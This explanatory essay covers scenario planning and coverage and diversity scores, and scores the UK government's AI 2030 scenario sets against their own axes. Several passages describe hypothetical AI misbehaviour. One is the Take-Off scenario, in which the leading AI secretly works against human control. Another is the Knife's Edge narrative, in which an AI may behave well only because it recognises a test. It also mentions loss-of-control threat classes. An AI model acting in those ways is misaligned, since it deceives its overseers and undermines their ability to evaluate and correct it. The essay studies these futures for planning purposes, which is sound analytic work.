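# What a coverage score says about a set of AI scenarios, and what it cannot say about the future

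## How scenario sets are built and how their spread is scored

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. Analysts describe a handful of different futures, and an organisation works out how its plans would fare in each. Each description is a scenario, and together they form a scenario set. The UK's Government Office for Science includes the method in its Futures Toolkit, a guide for government departments. The Office reasons that departments make decisions that affect people for decades, while a forecast from past trends assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. The British government has also used scenarios to think about advanced AI.

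Scenario planning became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. As Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, Shell's planners wrote scenarios ranging from oil producers restricting supply to no crisis at all. The company's leaders had therefore already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

A scenario has to be possible, but it need not be likely. It should also be free of contradictions, bear on the decision at hand, and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should differ from each other in structure, rather than repeat the same future with small changes. Coverage scores and diversity scores are attempts to measure how much they differ.

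### From uncertain factors to narratives

In the most common method, a group lists the forces that could shape the issue, picks the two that look most important and most uncertain, and uses them as the axes of a grid of four futures. *Scenarios*, a facilitation worksheet on the UK government's website, allows 45 to 60 minutes for developing the axes. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) gives the example of a project on the landscapes of New England, with one axis running from local to global connectedness and the other from low to high innovation in the use of natural resources. The method is easy and gives clearly different futures, but critics find two axes simplistic and say that working from the extremes polarises people's thinking.

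Seeve and Vilkkumaa's own method keeps more factors. Each factor is a variable, a feature on which analysts compare scenarios, and has a few possible values. For a hypothetical Finnish electricity company, they list six variables, including the electricity price, customer churn and the state of the Finnish economy. Three variables have four values each and three have three, so there are $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations with one value per variable. Each combination is a cell, and the cells together make up the variable space. To place a future in that space, an analyst needs an encoding, a rule that assigns the future one value on each variable.

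Some cells combine values that don't make sense together, so experts rate how well each pair of values can coexist. The analyst adds up the ratings to get a consistency total for each cell, drops the cells with low totals, picks three to five of the rest, and writes a narrative for each one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa used their version of this procedure to help the Finnish National Emergency Supply Organization.

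The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with four values each give $4^{10}$ cells, just over a million. Some analysts keep the list of variables short for this reason, but Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that this can leave out an important uncertainty. They propose a faster algorithm that lets a group keep all the variables it has thought of, though it doesn't help with variables that nobody in the group has thought of.

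### Counting what a set reaches

Suppose an analyst compares AI scenarios on two variables. The pace of AI progress can be slow, steady or fast. Access to the strongest systems can extend to a few companies, many companies or anyone. That makes nine cells. To do arithmetic, the analyst places the three values of each variable at 0, ½ and 1, which already assumes that the steps between them are equal. A first set, the "corner set", holds three scenarios:

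- slow progress, a few companies: (0, 0)
- fast progress, a few companies: (1, 0)
- slow progress, anyone: (0, 1)

The simplest coverage score is the range that the set reaches on each variable. Writing $x_{ij}$ for the value of scenario $i$ on variable $j$,

$$R_j = \max_i x_{ij} - \min_i x_{ij}.$$

The corner set has a range of 1 on both variables, which is the maximum, even though none of its scenarios has steady progress.

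A more demanding score is the share of cells that the set occupies. If variable $j$ has $M_j$ values and there are $J$ variables, then

$$C = \frac{\text{number of occupied cells}}{M_1 \times M_2 \times \dots \times M_J}.$$

The corner set scores 3/9, or 33%, the highest score possible for three scenarios. In a larger space, the score is close to useless for a set small enough for people to read, because four scenarios for the electricity company would occupy only 4 of 1,728 cells, about 0.2%.

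Software testers face the same explosion of combinations, and one of their answers is to count pairs of values:

$$P = \frac{\text{number of value pairs that occur together in some scenario}}{\sum_{j<k} M_j M_k}.$$

With two variables, each value pair is a cell, so the corner set gets 3/9 again. With more variables, the two scores can differ. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei take four tests of a program with four on/off inputs. The inputs form six pairs with four possible settings each, which makes 24 value pairs. The tests include 19 of these, or 79%, according to a paper with the same title. A stricter rule counts a pair of inputs only if all four of its settings appear, and only two of the six pairs pass, or 33%. The same four tests occupy 4 of the 16 cells, or 25%.

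Counting single values is even more lenient. Seeve and Vilkkumaa look for the smallest number of consistent combinations that together include every value of every variable. For the electricity company, four scenarios are enough if consistency is ignored, because no variable has more than four values. Those four scenarios would include at most 60 of the 183 value pairs. The company's analyst could therefore accurately report that the same four scenarios cover 100% of values, at most 33% of value pairs, or 0.2% of cells.

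### Measuring distance

Other scores treat scenarios as points and measure how far apart they lie. The main ones come from statistics, where people use them to decide which runs of a computer model to carry out. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, give a general distance formula, and its simplest case adds up the differences variable by variable:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_j |x_j - y_j|.$$

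Two diversity scores follow for a set of $n$ scenarios, the mean distance and the smallest distance:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<k} d(x_i, x_k), \qquad d_{\min} = \min_{i \neq k} d(x_i, x_k).$$

In the corner set the three distances are 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1.33 and the smallest is 1.

The remaining score is about the empty parts of the space. For every cell, find the distance to the nearest scenario, then keep the largest of these distances:

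$$h = \max_x \min_i d(x, x_i).$$

Lower values of this coverage score are better. The corner set has $h = 1$. Its worst-covered cells are the one with fast progress and access for anyone and the one in the middle of the grid, each one unit from the nearest scenario.

In a second set, the "line set", many companies have access in all three scenarios, and progress is slow in one, steady in another and fast in the third.

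| Set | Range on pace | Range on access | Share of cells (and of value pairs) | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Worst-covered cell to nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner set | 1 | 1 | 3/9 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Line set | 1 | 0 | 3/9 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The corner set does better on both diversity scores. The line set does better on the last column, even though access never changes across its scenarios, because it runs through the middle of the grid and every other cell is one step away. Both sets cover the same share of cells.

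The scores disagree because they measure different properties. A set with a large smallest distance has its points well spread out, while a set with a low $h$ leaves no part of the space far from a point. *Robust designs for Gaussian process emulation of computer experiments* (2025) makes much the same distinction. Lin and Tang add that maximising the smallest distance tends to push points toward the boundary. In a scenario set, those points are extreme futures, which may suit a planner who wants a hard test but not one who wants a scenario near whatever happens.

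In this small grid, one set can match the corner set on range and both diversity scores and also match the line set's 0.5 in the last column. Its three scenarios are slow progress with many companies, fast progress with a few companies, and fast progress with anyone. An analyst who looked only at the mean and smallest distances could not tell it from the corner set. It still lacks a scenario with steady progress. Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn about this kind of gap, because methods that maximise distance can leave out values that the participants thought relevant and plausible.

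### Scenario Diversity Analysis

In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) use the distance between scenarios to build sets, a method they call Scenario Diversity Analysis. It starts from a list of variables and their values and generates the sets whose scenarios differ most. The method is meant to avoid conservative sets, in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and unbalanced sets, which mix cautious and extreme scenarios without a guiding principle.

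The score behind it, as Eker and Kwakkel describe it in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (2018), is a weighted sum of the two diversity scores:

$$D = w\,\bar d + (1 - w)\,d_{\min},$$

where the analyst picks a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The second term is there for a good reason. Consider a set with one scenario at (0, 0) and two identical scenarios at (1, 1). Its mean distance is 1.33, the same as the corner set's, although it contains only two futures. With $w = ½$ the corner set scores 1.17 and the set with the duplicate scores 0.67.

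Carlsen and his co-authors tried the method on the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse. That alone is a weak criticism, because only the top-scoring sets of all possible sets are maximally diverse, and a set written with other aims in mind will usually not be one of them.

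Later results were more favorable. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, applied the analysis to six major global sets and found relatively good diversity. This finding describes where the scenarios lie on the variables in the analysis, so a variable that was left out could not have lowered any set's score.

The 2024 study also reports a trade-off between covering more of the space and adding redundancy, which Carlsen and colleagues connect to the classic ways of laying out a set and to the number of scenarios in it. The small grid shows how such a trade-off can arise when a fourth scenario, with fast progress and many companies, is added to the corner set. The share of cells rises from 3/9 to 4/9, and the distance from the worst-covered cell to its nearest scenario falls from 1 to 0.5. But the new scenario is only 0.5 from the one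 with fast progress and a few companies, so the smallest distance between scenarios halves and the mean distance falls from 1.33 to 1.25. Part of this pattern is general, since an extra scenario can never lower the share of cells or raise the smallest distance. Coverage scores therefore favour large sets, while diversity scores based on the smallest distance favour small ones.

Spread alone also doesn't show which futures would be harmful. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, study infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins and choose scenarios that expose a policy's weak points and also differ from one another. Eker and Kwakkel do something similar with a textbook problem about lake pollution. They first keep only the scenarios in which every outcome falls in the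 undesirable half of its range, then search those for the most diverse subset. They measure distances between the model's outcomes, so the variables in a score can describe results as well as causes. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, use optimisation to look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive.

"Coverage" has another meaning in scenario discovery, where analysts run a simulation model many times and apply statistical algorithms to the results. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* explains that the aim is to find regions of the model's inputs where a policy performs unacceptably. Coverage is then the share of the cases of interest that fall inside the region. If a policy fails in 200 runs and the region contains 150 of them, coverage is 75%. This figure measures how well a region captures those cases within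 one model, not how much of a variable space a scenario set reaches.

### From the score to the world

Software testers have an advantage over scenario analysts because the program fixes the list of inputs. Kuhn and colleagues can therefore identify the combinations that no test includes and warn that nobody knows what the code will do with them. A scenario analyst has to choose which variables to list, and all the scores above depend on that choice.

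The *Polyscene* paper shows how complete a set can look on such a list. Abdelwahed and colleagues' software lets the analyst choose the variables, then returns one scenario for each outcome on those variables that an acceptable chain of events can reach within a fixed limit. One case study starts from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs of countries is either at war or not, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ cells. With a limit of five events, the software returns eight scenarios, which cover 100% of the cells it can reach and 0.02% of all cells. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, and one of the scenarios ends with each of them, which is a respectable result.

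The other case study is about how a closed or diverted shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. The software found three outcomes for the Suez Canal within the same budget. The set included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but it missed the production stops of January 2024. It still had the highest possible score because it contained every outcome that its variables and budget allowed.

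## What is lost when a future is reduced to a few variables

Nobody could list every feature of a real future. An encoding keeps one value for each chosen variable and discards everything else.

### What a perfect score proves

Write $F$ for the set of whole futures and $X$ for the set of cells. The encoding is a map

$$e: F \to X, \qquad e(f) = (x_1, \dots, x_J),$$

where $x_j$ is the value of the future $f$ on variable $j$. The map is many-to-one. On the grid of AI pace and access, take a future with fast progress in which a few private companies hold the strongest systems. Now take another in which progress is just as fast but a government has seized those companies. Both futures land in the same cell, fast progress with a few companies.

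A scenario set $S$ occupies 100% of cells exactly when $e(S) = X$, which means only that every cell holds at least one scenario. One scenario is enough to fill a cell, so a perfect score doesn't show that the set represents the different futures within each cell. It also doesn't show that every future has a cell. Writing $e: F \to X$ assumes that every future does, but we can't check this from the score, because a future with no cell changes neither the number of occupied cells nor the total number of cells.

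*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of test methods for self-driving cars, describes some methods that group driving scenarios by their features and keep typical ones. Their coverage depends on the list of features being complete, and even then they cover only the space those features define.

### Four kinds of loss

Different futures end up in the same cell when a variable is omitted or a category is too coarse. A future can also fail to fit any cell, either because it lies outside a variable's range or because the variable no longer makes sense in that future.

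An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the country had prepared for a pandemic. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how those preparations failed against COVID-19 because they omitted a variable, the spread of the disease by people without symptoms. The register would still have passed if an analyst had scored it on whether it included a severe pandemic.

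The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* offers European decision-makers three projections for the next 36 months and assigns each a probability: Plateau (5%), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated Pace (45%). The projections differ only in the speed of AI progress, and the institute treats policy, adoption and society's response as consequences of that speed. It describes the three as "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", which is fair for the one variable it uses. But it explains the phrase by saying that one of the three will most closely describe what happens, which would be true of any three projections.

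For each of ten areas of life, the institute also gives a fourth description, headed "If done right". In the one for jobs, people share the gains broadly and work 10 to 20 hours a week. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a society reaches that outcome. Adding "done right" as a second variable with two values gives six combinations, and the three projections cover at most three of them.

Solar power is the standard example of a range that was too narrow. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) compares 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020 with what happened. The projections came from integrated assessment models, a widely used type of global energy-economy model. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over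 ten years, costs drop to 77% of their starting level at the average projected rate, 54% at 6% a year, and 20% at 15% a year.

If an analyst had divided the range from those models, zero to 6%, into three bands and written a scenario for each, the set would have scored 100% without containing what happened in the following decade. Almost three thousand projections missed it because the models shared assumptions. Way and colleagues blame assumed limits on how fast renewables could grow, and "floor costs" below which the modellers assumed prices would never fall, though real prices repeatedly did.

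The appliedAI Institute calls the Plateau scenario the "generally accepted lower boundary" for progress and treats the impacts described there as the minimum to expect. A war that cut off the supply of chips could leave people with less AI than they have today, and the impacts could then fall below that minimum.

An open-ended top band, such as "6% a year or more", would have included the real decade. But the band would be coarser, because it would group a yearly fall of 7%, which leaves costs at 48% of their starting level after ten years, with a yearly fall of 15%.

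Variables with only two values often produce categories that are too coarse. In the six-country study by Abdelwahed and colleagues, the United States and Iran count as having been at war from 22 to 24 June 2025, and Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to the end of the study period in January 2026. The study is meant for an organisation that trades with these countries, which would need very different plans for a war of three days and one of almost four years. The "no war" value is no more precise, since it covers both a peace settlement and a frozen stalemate.

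Coarse categories also make a high score easier to get. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) points out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would be enough to cover every moment in a set of driving data. The database could still lack the path of a car that mattered. With only one category, any scenario would give a perfect score. Omitting a variable is the extreme case of coarse categories, because it merges all of that variable's values into one.

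In the same study, de Gelder and colleagues used drone footage of German motorways and sorted what happened around each vehicle into ten categories, several of which describe what the car in front is doing. They also had 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Every one of the 180 combinations of tag and category turned up at least ten times, so coverage of the declared list was 100%. Yet about a quarter of the recorded time belonged to no category, because the list had none for having no car in front. At those times, it makes no sense to ask whether the car in front is cruising, accelerating or braking.

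Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", closes the gap completely. The researchers could find the missing category because they had a recording to compare with their list. Scenario analysts have no recording of the future, so a gap like this can go unnoticed until someone thinks of the missing case or it happens.

The AI projections may include a variable that loses its meaning in some futures. Under Plateau, the appliedAI Institute expects startups to reach $10 million in annual revenue with 20 employees instead of 50. Under Accelerated Pace, it writes that the concept of a startup "dissolves", which would leave the number of employees a startup needs without a value. The wording may be partly rhetorical, because the institute also expects one-person companies worth a billion dollars, and those have a headcount. The education projections give a more convincing example. Under Continued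 Pace, traditional exams become meaningless because AI produces expert-level work. An analyst could still enter an exam pass rate in a cell, but it would no longer measure what students know.

### What omitted variables do to the arithmetic

The effect of an omitted variable on the share of occupied cells is easy to calculate. Take $n$ scenarios, each in its own cell, in a space of $N$ cells, so that $C = n/N$. Now add $m$ variables that the analyst had left out, with two values each. Every old cell splits into $2^m$ new ones, while the scenarios still occupy only $n$ cells:

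$$C' = \frac{n}{2^m N} = \frac{C}{2^m}.$$

Adding one omitted variable lowers a perfect score to 50%, adding three lowers it to 12.5%, and adding ten lowers it to less than 0.1%. The drop can be smaller if the original set had several scenarios in the same cell, because the new variables may separate them.

Mengesha and colleagues want governments to know which capabilities they would need in an AI crisis, such as the ability to contain a model that is already in use. They collect a library of scenarios and rate each capability against each scenario. They worry about lopsided libraries, noting that 12 of 15 planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency were about terrorism. To avoid this, they fix a list of axes in advance and look for one scenario for every combination of values.

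They define six axes, each with two values:

- **Concentration:** a few actors or many have the capability.
- **Harm type:** the harm is tangible or intangible.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI systems have started to improve themselves, or they have not.
- **Autonomy:** the AI carries out the decisive action by itself, or a human has to approve it.
- **Intent:** somebody aims at the outcome, or nobody does.
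- **Legitimacy:** the actor has authority to use the capability for this purpose, or does not.

Each of the four classes of threat uses only three of the six.

| Class of threat | Axes used | Axes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentration, harm type, self-improvement | Autonomy, intent, legitimacy |
| Power concentration | Intent, legitimacy, autonomy | Concentration, harm type, self-improvement |
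| AI and biology | Intent, legitimacy, concentration | Harm type, self-improvement, autonomy |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent, concentration, autonomy | Harm type, self-improvement, legitimacy |

Three axes give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so a class with one scenario for each scores 8 out of 8. All six axes give $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and the same eight scenarios cover at most 8 of them, or 12.5%.

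This comparison is somewhat unfair to the library, because some of the 64 combinations are barely possible. For example, power concentration is close to a contradiction when the capability is spread among many actors. But implausibility doesn't explain the gaps on every axis. The library uses self-improvement to define scenarios only in the loss-of-control class, although a government facing a cyberattack would also want to know whether the attacker's AI had been improving itself.

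Scenarios that fill a low share of cells can still vary on the omitted axes. Six two-valued axes have 60 possible pairs of values from different axes. Eight scenarios that cover every combination on the three chosen axes would include only 33 of these pairs, or 55%, if they all had the same values on the three unused axes. Eight carefully chosen scenarios could include all 60. For example, each unused axis could be matched with a different two of the chosen axes, taking its first value when those two both take their first value or both take their second, and its second value otherwise. Both sets score 8 out of 8 on the chosen axes and 8 out of 64 on all six. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to code every scenario on all six axes, but Mengesha and colleagues assign each class only its own three.

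The library has gaps even on the chosen axes. Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but the rating matrix has 28 and a chart in the same paper shows 29, so at least three combinations have no scenario. Mengesha and colleagues do not explain the gaps. They drew every scenario from published sources, so perhaps nobody had published one that fitted, or perhaps some combinations made no sense.

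Two selection rules also affect which scenario represents each cell. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe one, so a milder crisis could be dropped without changing the score. The team also preferred classes and scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. That preference makes sense for planning an emergency response, but it makes slow or diffuse damage less likely to be included, and nothing in the design corrects for it in the three classes that don't use the harm-type axis.

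A scenario may also have no clear value on the legitimacy axis, which records whether an actor has authority to use a capability. The power-concentration class relies on this axis. If two rival governments each claim that authority, their dispute is over who gets to decide whether an actor has it.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe undeclared dimensions as potentially biased, and write that "a different team would draw a different space". They think fixing the axes in advance makes the bias visible but doesn't remove it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by another team, uses seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Only intent is also named among Mengesha and colleagues' axes. If the other six each had two values and did not overlap with those axes, the combined space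 would have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ cells, and a class of eight scenarios would occupy 0.2% of them.

The choice of axes also affects the advice. The team ranks each capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps. Every scenario counts equally, so the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the ranking. In their pilot, results varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes, which they take as a sign that the axes matter more than the class labels. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities by then and treat the results as tentative. If the pattern holds, leaving out an axis could change which capabilities rank highest.

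### One story for each outcome

Abdelwahed and colleagues' software, Polyscene, follows its encoding more strictly than a workshop could. The analyst writes a model of the subject that lists the facts that can hold, the actions each actor can take, and "happenings", such as accidents, that nobody chooses. Each action has preconditions and effects. A script fills in the starting situation from news and other data. The software then searches for chains of events and rejects those that contradict themselves, contain actions with no motive or connection to the rest of the story, change nothing the user is concerned about, or end as the user already expected.

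Many chains of events survive, and the software compares them only by their final values on the analyst's variables. Two chains count as one scenario if they reach the same values by different routes or differ only in facts outside those variables. For each set of final values, the software keeps the first chain its search finds, regardless of how likely that chain is.

The story that represents an outcome can be an odd one. In one outcome of the six-country study, the only war is between Iran and the United States, and in its story Iran masses forces and strikes the United States. The two countries did fight in June 2025, but the United States struck first, hitting three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day.

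The set did well when judged by pairs. It put five of the 15 pairs at war in at least one scenario, including all three that later fought. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the achievement, because some pairs were already hostile in 2021 and the researchers built the model after the wars. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

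The result is weaker when judged by cells, each of which specifies all 15 pairs at once. Russia and Ukraine were at war continuously from February 2022, so the cells with only an Iran–Israel war or only an Iran–US war never occurred. The cell with only a Russia–Ukraine war did occur, including at the end of the study period. All three wars were under way from 22 to 24 June 2025, but none of the eight scenarios ends in the cell with all three.

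The limit of five events explains at least part of this. A war needs a mobilisation and a strike, plus a threat beforehand if the two countries are not already hostile, so several wars need a long chain of events. With a limit of seven, the software finds 11 outcomes instead of eight. The three new ones all have two wars, and one combines Russia–Ukraine with Iran–US. The three-war cell is still missing and would need an even longer chain, if the model can reach it at all.

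A scenario can also match the coded outcome while getting both the cause and the response wrong, as happened with the Panama Canal. The study describes each shipping route by three yes-or-no variables: whether the route is closed, whether shipping lines have diverted, and whether a manufacturer has stopped a production line. From mid-2023 a drought reduced traffic through the canal, and in January 2024 the shipping company Maersk began moving the cargo of one service across Panama by rail. Abdelwahed and colleagues code this as route not closed, shipping diverted and production not stopped, and their set includes a scenario with the same code. In that scenario, something blocks the canal, ships go around South America through the Strait of Magellan, and the authorities clear the blockage.

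A manufacturer that relied on that match could prepare badly. A blockage can end within days, as the one at Suez did in March 2021, but a drought can last for months. Moving cargo by train across Panama also causes different delays from shipping it around a continent. The value "diverted" covers both one service switching to rail and many companies rerouting their ships away from the Red Sea.

The cause and the response are missing for different reasons. The model has no rail link, so no search could have produced one. The model does include low water, but the software probably left it out because it returns only one story per outcome and had already used the blockage for this one. Showing several stories per outcome might bring the drought back, but somebody would have to think of the railway and add it to the model.

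The production stops missing from the Suez set are harder to classify. Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 after the Red Sea diversions delayed deliveries. The model has a variable for production stops, and Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute their absence to the limit of five events. They say a stop requires seven events: a disruption, three late deliveries, two withdrawals from stock and the stop itself. But with a limit of seven, the software still found only the same three outcomes for Suez, none with a production stop. A higher limit may well produce one, but the published runs don't show it.

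The score doesn't reflect any of these differences. In the six-country study, the set scores 100% of what it can reach whether the limit is four events and five outcomes or seven events and 11 outcomes. Adding a railway to the Panama model wouldn't raise the score either, because the railway belongs in a cell that is already full.

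## Two UK government sets of AI scenarios, scored on their own variables

The UK Government Office for Science has published two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030. Both give every scenario a code from 1 to 5 on each variable, so anyone can calculate their coverage and diversity scores. The Office wrote the first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in 2023 and published it in April 2025. Departments across government used it to test their policies. The Office published a revised set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

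### The 2023 set

The Office worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it listed 27 uncertainties about AI and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each group, it then described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which became the ends of an axis.

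Two extremes on each of five axes give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The Government Office for Science checked each extreme against all the others and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and five became scenarios. The Office concedes that its two-valued axes were unrealistically simple. It used them to reduce the number of combinations, then restored detail when it wrote the narratives and coded the finished scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5.

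| 2023 axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI 'Wild West' | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A high code means more open access on the second axis and safer AI on the third. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers release powerful agents, and accidents and attacks follow. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, large technology companies own reliable but narrow systems that replace workers. The 'Wild West' has a crowded market of moderately capable tools, many of which criminals use. In Knife's Edge, a large company launches a system that may be general AI, and nobody can fully test it. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow.

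The Office deliberately made all five scenarios unpleasant in some way. It wanted officials to test policies on them, so it assumed no new action by the UK government. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need such action, so the Office left out largely favourable futures, though it stressed that they were plausible and described one separately as a vision.

It also described ten "wildcards" outside the set as possible but unlikely by 2030. They included a self-improving superintelligence, people meeting their social needs through AI and growing apart, and a movement campaigning for the protection of AI systems.

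### The 2026 revision

For the second set, the Government Office for Science reviewed its five uncertainties, decided that they still captured the main ones, and made small changes after comments from peer reviewers. The largest change was the addition of a sixth axis, labour displacement. Effects on jobs had been part of the use axis, and the Office separated them so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. It also moved constraints such as computing power from the access axis to the capability axis and renamed most of the axes. Access became "distribution and model access", safety became "security" and use became "adoption".

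Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations. The Office describes a shortlist and a vote only for the original set, so the new scenarios seem to have come from rewriting the old ones rather than from a new search of the combinations. Four of the five new scenarios closely resemble ones in the original set. The fifth, Augmented Growth, does not, and the Office added it to balance risks with opportunities.

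| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Slow Burn is based on AI Disappoints, and Open Frontier on the 'Wild West'. Transformation Economy replaces AI Disrupts the Workforce. Take-Off merges the two 2023 scenarios with a capability of 5, which the Office thought overlapped. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly works against human control.

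These codes come from the headings of the narratives, and one of them conflicts with an annex to the same report. According to the annex, the Office raised Slow Burn's access code from 1 to 2, but the code is 3 in both the heading and the description of the scenario's chart, so 3 is probably right. Using 2 instead would not change the scores below, because Slow Burn would move one step closer to two of the other scenarios and one step further from the remaining two, leaving the mean distance the same.

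### Working out the scores

The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences between their codes on each axis. Slow Burn and Take-Off differ by 4 on capability, 1 on distribution, 3 on security, 3 on adoption, 4 on displacement and 2 on cooperation, so they are 17 apart. Two scenarios at opposite ends of all six axes would be $6 \times 4 = 24$ apart. The distances between the ten pairs of scenarios total 116, for a mean of 11.6, or 0.48 of the maximum. For the 2023 scenarios, the ten distances total 88, for a mean of 8.8 out of a possible 20, or 0.44.

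| Score | 2023 set, five axes | 2026 set without displacement | 2026 set, six axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes reached from 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Codes used at least once | 16 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 24 of 30 |
| Cells occupied | 5 of 3,125 (0.16%) | 5 of 3,125 (0.16%) | 5 of 15,625 (0.03%) |
| Value pairs included | 49 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 75 of 375 (20%) |
| Mean distance, as a share of the maximum | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
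| Smallest distance, as a share of the maximum | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

With five scenarios, the mean distance between pairs on any axis can't exceed 0.60. The most spread-out arrangement puts two scenarios at one end and three at the other, so six of the ten pairs are four steps apart and the other four pairs have the same score. The 2023 access axis has this arrangement, with three 1s and two 5s.

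Codes picked at random would give a mean distance of 0.40 on average. By a rough calculation, about one random set in four would do as well as the 2023 set, and about one in twenty as well as the 2026 set. But random sets would contain many incoherent futures. The Office had to write five coherent ones, which rules out many of the most spread-out sets.

The revision improved most of these scores. The exception is the share of cells, which fell to a fifth of its former value when the Office added an axis but kept the number of scenarios at five. An official comparing the editions by that score would conclude that the set got worse when the Office separated job losses from use.

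### Gaps that the scores can reveal

The clearest gap in the 2023 set is on cooperation, where no scenario has a code above 3 and the codes span only half the possible range. Calculating the range on each of the five axes would have shown this immediately. The gap on use was smaller, with only the lowest code missing. Both gaps had closed by 2026, when Slow Burn has a code of 1 on adoption and Augmented Growth has a 5 on cooperation.

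The analyst couldn't have known from the range alone whether the gap on cooperation was a mistake. The Office had deliberately left out favourable futures, which it says would likely include stronger international collaboration. So the gap may have followed from a decision about how officials would use the set.

The new range also depends on a single code. Augmented Growth is the only 2026 scenario with a cooperation code above 3. The heading gives it a 5, but the written description of its chart puts cooperation at around 4. The heading is the better evidence because the chart descriptions are imprecise (one puts a displacement code just above 0, on a scale that starts at 1). But if the true code were 4, the set would no longer reach the end of the cooperation axis.

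Other gaps appear only when an analyst looks at two axes together. If 1 and 2 count as low, 4 and 5 count as high, and 3 is ignored, each pair of axes has four possible combinations. The five axes that the editions share form ten pairs, which gives 40 combinations in all. The 2023 set includes 24 of them and the 2026 set includes 23, so the new set is very slightly narrower by this count, although its mean distance is larger.

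The 2026 set lost eight of the 2023 combinations and gained seven new ones. Four of the lost combinations involve capability, and the other four involve low use. In 2023, two scenarios had the highest capability. One had open access, unsafe AI and low use, and the other had controlled access, safer AI and high use. The Office merged them, and only Take-Off now has a capability above 3. No 2026 scenario combines very capable AI with high security, open access or low adoption.

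Suppose a department tests a plan on all five scenarios and the plan fails only in Take-Off. Take-Off has more capable AI, worse security and higher displacement than any other scenario, so the department couldn't tell which of the three was responsible. It could at least rule out low cooperation as the sole cause, because Transformation Economy has the same cooperation code and the plan works there.

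The Government Office for Science argues for leaving out secure, very capable AI because it expects safety measures to lag behind capability, and to lag further when capability grows fast. Yet the Knife's Edge scenario, with a capability of 5 and a safety of 4, passed the coherence checks in 2023. In its narrative, evaluators can't tell whether the AI is safe or merely behaves well because it recognises a test, so the 4 may record what people in that future believe about the AI rather than how safe it is. The Office changed the safety code to 1 in Take-Off, partly because this reflected the scenario's themes more accurately. If the 4 was too high, neither set contains a future in which people have built very capable AI and made it secure.

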